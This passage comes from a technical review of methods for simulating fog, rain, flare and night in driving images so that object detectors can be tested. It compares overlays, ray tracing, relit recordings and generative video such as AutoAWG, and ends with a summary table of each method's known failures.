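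But an overlay changes the pixels without changing the light in the scene. Fog painted on a sunny photograph leaves hard shadows on the road, but real fog thick enough to hide a car would soften them. Painted rain leaves the asphalt dry, without reflections or shine from headlights. Even SCOPE, whose rain model traces light through the drops, had to take its wet roads from CARLA. Overlays are therefore better for answering narrow questions, such as how much contrast a detector needs, than for testing how it performs on a rainy evening.

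Flare is particularly hard to add realistically to a photograph. A photograph may store a white van and a headlight at the same value of 255, even if the headlight is a thousand times brighter. The strength of real flare depends on that lost brightness, so whoever adds the flare has to guess how bright the headlight was. *ISETHDR* also objects that pasting in a ready-made flare ignores the size of the lamp. A lens spreads the light from every point of a lamp, so the flare around a wide headlight has a different shape from the flare around a small one.

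*AegisBench* (2026), which tests the detection of people in aerial search-and-rescue images, notes that overlays let researchers attribute a failure to one condition but measure only a detector's response to modelled optics. The benchmark also applies its effects one at a time, whereas a real flood at night combines several.

The low-light effect in *AegisBench* drove recall to zero, but it combines less light, more noise and a blue tint. *AegisBench* proposes testing these separately at the same average brightness, to find out whether the darkness or the noise was responsible. The same test would work on driving images, and it would show how much the near-absence of noise in CARLA's night scenes affects detection.

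### Generative weather editing

Image generators can add the shadows and wet reflections that overlays leave out. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared four generators with two overlay programs on 40 clear-day driving photographs. Three AI models judged whether each result was convincing and whether the scene had stayed the same. They accepted the best generator's images about 3.6 times as often as the best overlay program's. Fog was the easiest condition to generate, and night remained difficult. The generators date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

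This comparison doesn't show that the images are suitable for a sweep. Ruck and colleagues didn't run a detector on them. They also left open how reliably a generator produces a requested condition, which a sweep needs it to do at every step. A request for "slightly thicker fog" doesn't specify an optical range, and the generator may move a tree or change a car while adding the fog.

Video generators for driving are designed to prevent such changes. *AutoAWG* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Xiaomi that extracts a depth map and line drawings from a real video, then uses them to generate a version with new weather. Vehicles, pedestrians and signs get the most detailed outlines, so the original labels still fit.

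Hu and colleagues also measured how a detector responds. They ran the same pretrained 3D detector on real frames from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and on generated versions with the same labels:

| Frames | mAP, real | mAP, generated | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.355 | 0.338 | 5% |
| Rain | 0.344 | 0.293 | 15% |
| Night | 0.180 | 0.165 | 9% |

An older generator, MagicDrive-V2, scored 0.182 on all frames, so AutoAWG preserves objects far better. But the detector could still miss different objects in the real and generated frames, even with similar average scores. If it finds 60 of 100 pedestrians in each set, as few as 20 could be found in both. The real and generated frames share their labels, so comparing the detections object by object would be straightforward.

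Preserving objects can also conflict with testing detectors. AutoAWG's training gives extra weight to keeping vehicles and pedestrians recognisable, and a small drop in the detection score counts as success. If the generator keeps a pedestrian's outline visible when real darkness would hide it, the detector will find a pedestrian in the test that it would miss on the road.

The fog may also look wrong as the car moves. AutoAWG learned fog from short videos that Hu and colleagues made by gradually zooming in on still photographs. In these videos, a distant car grows larger but its contrast stays the same, whereas in real fog the car becomes clearer as the camera approaches. A test based on detection distance depends on this change.

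Newer systems generate longer videos from more cameras. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) produces 297 frames for each of seven views and assesses video quality on 91 driving samples. Good quality makes the videos more useful, but a detector may still give different results on them than on real roads.

That kind of evidence is rare across simulation research. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. About three-quarters tried to reduce the differences, but only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both image similarity and driving behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that including real-world content doesn't by itself show that a simulated test gives the same result as a physical one. A relit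 or generated video can therefore look far more realistic than CARLA and still be a worse test of a detector.

For now, these methods are most useful for retesting a failure that a CARLA sweep has already found. The best method depends on the suspected cause. For example, ray tracing suits cases where the detector misses an object beside bright headlights, while repainted frames can show whether a daytime miss comes from CARLA's artificial textures.

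| Method | Light in physical units | Sensor model | Scene control | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray tracing (*ISETHDR*) | Yes | Detailed, with noise and lens scatter | Full, but static scenes | No reflections between lens elements |
| Relit recordings (LightSim) | No, estimated from photographs | None; keeps the original camera's look | Sun, sky and vehicles, by day only | Old shadows and glare remain |
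| Recoloured reconstructions (PAM-ToD) | No | None | Only times of day with reference images | Poor shadow edges and reflections |
| Repainted CARLA frames (CARLA2Real) | No | Imitates the cameras of a real dataset | Same as CARLA | May replace the light under test |
| Overlays | Fog can have a set optical range | Keeps the original camera's look | Strength of one effect at a time | No new shadows or wet reflections |
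| Generative video (AutoAWG) | No | Learned from real videos | Type of weather, without a calibrated strength | May keep objects visible that real weather would hide |
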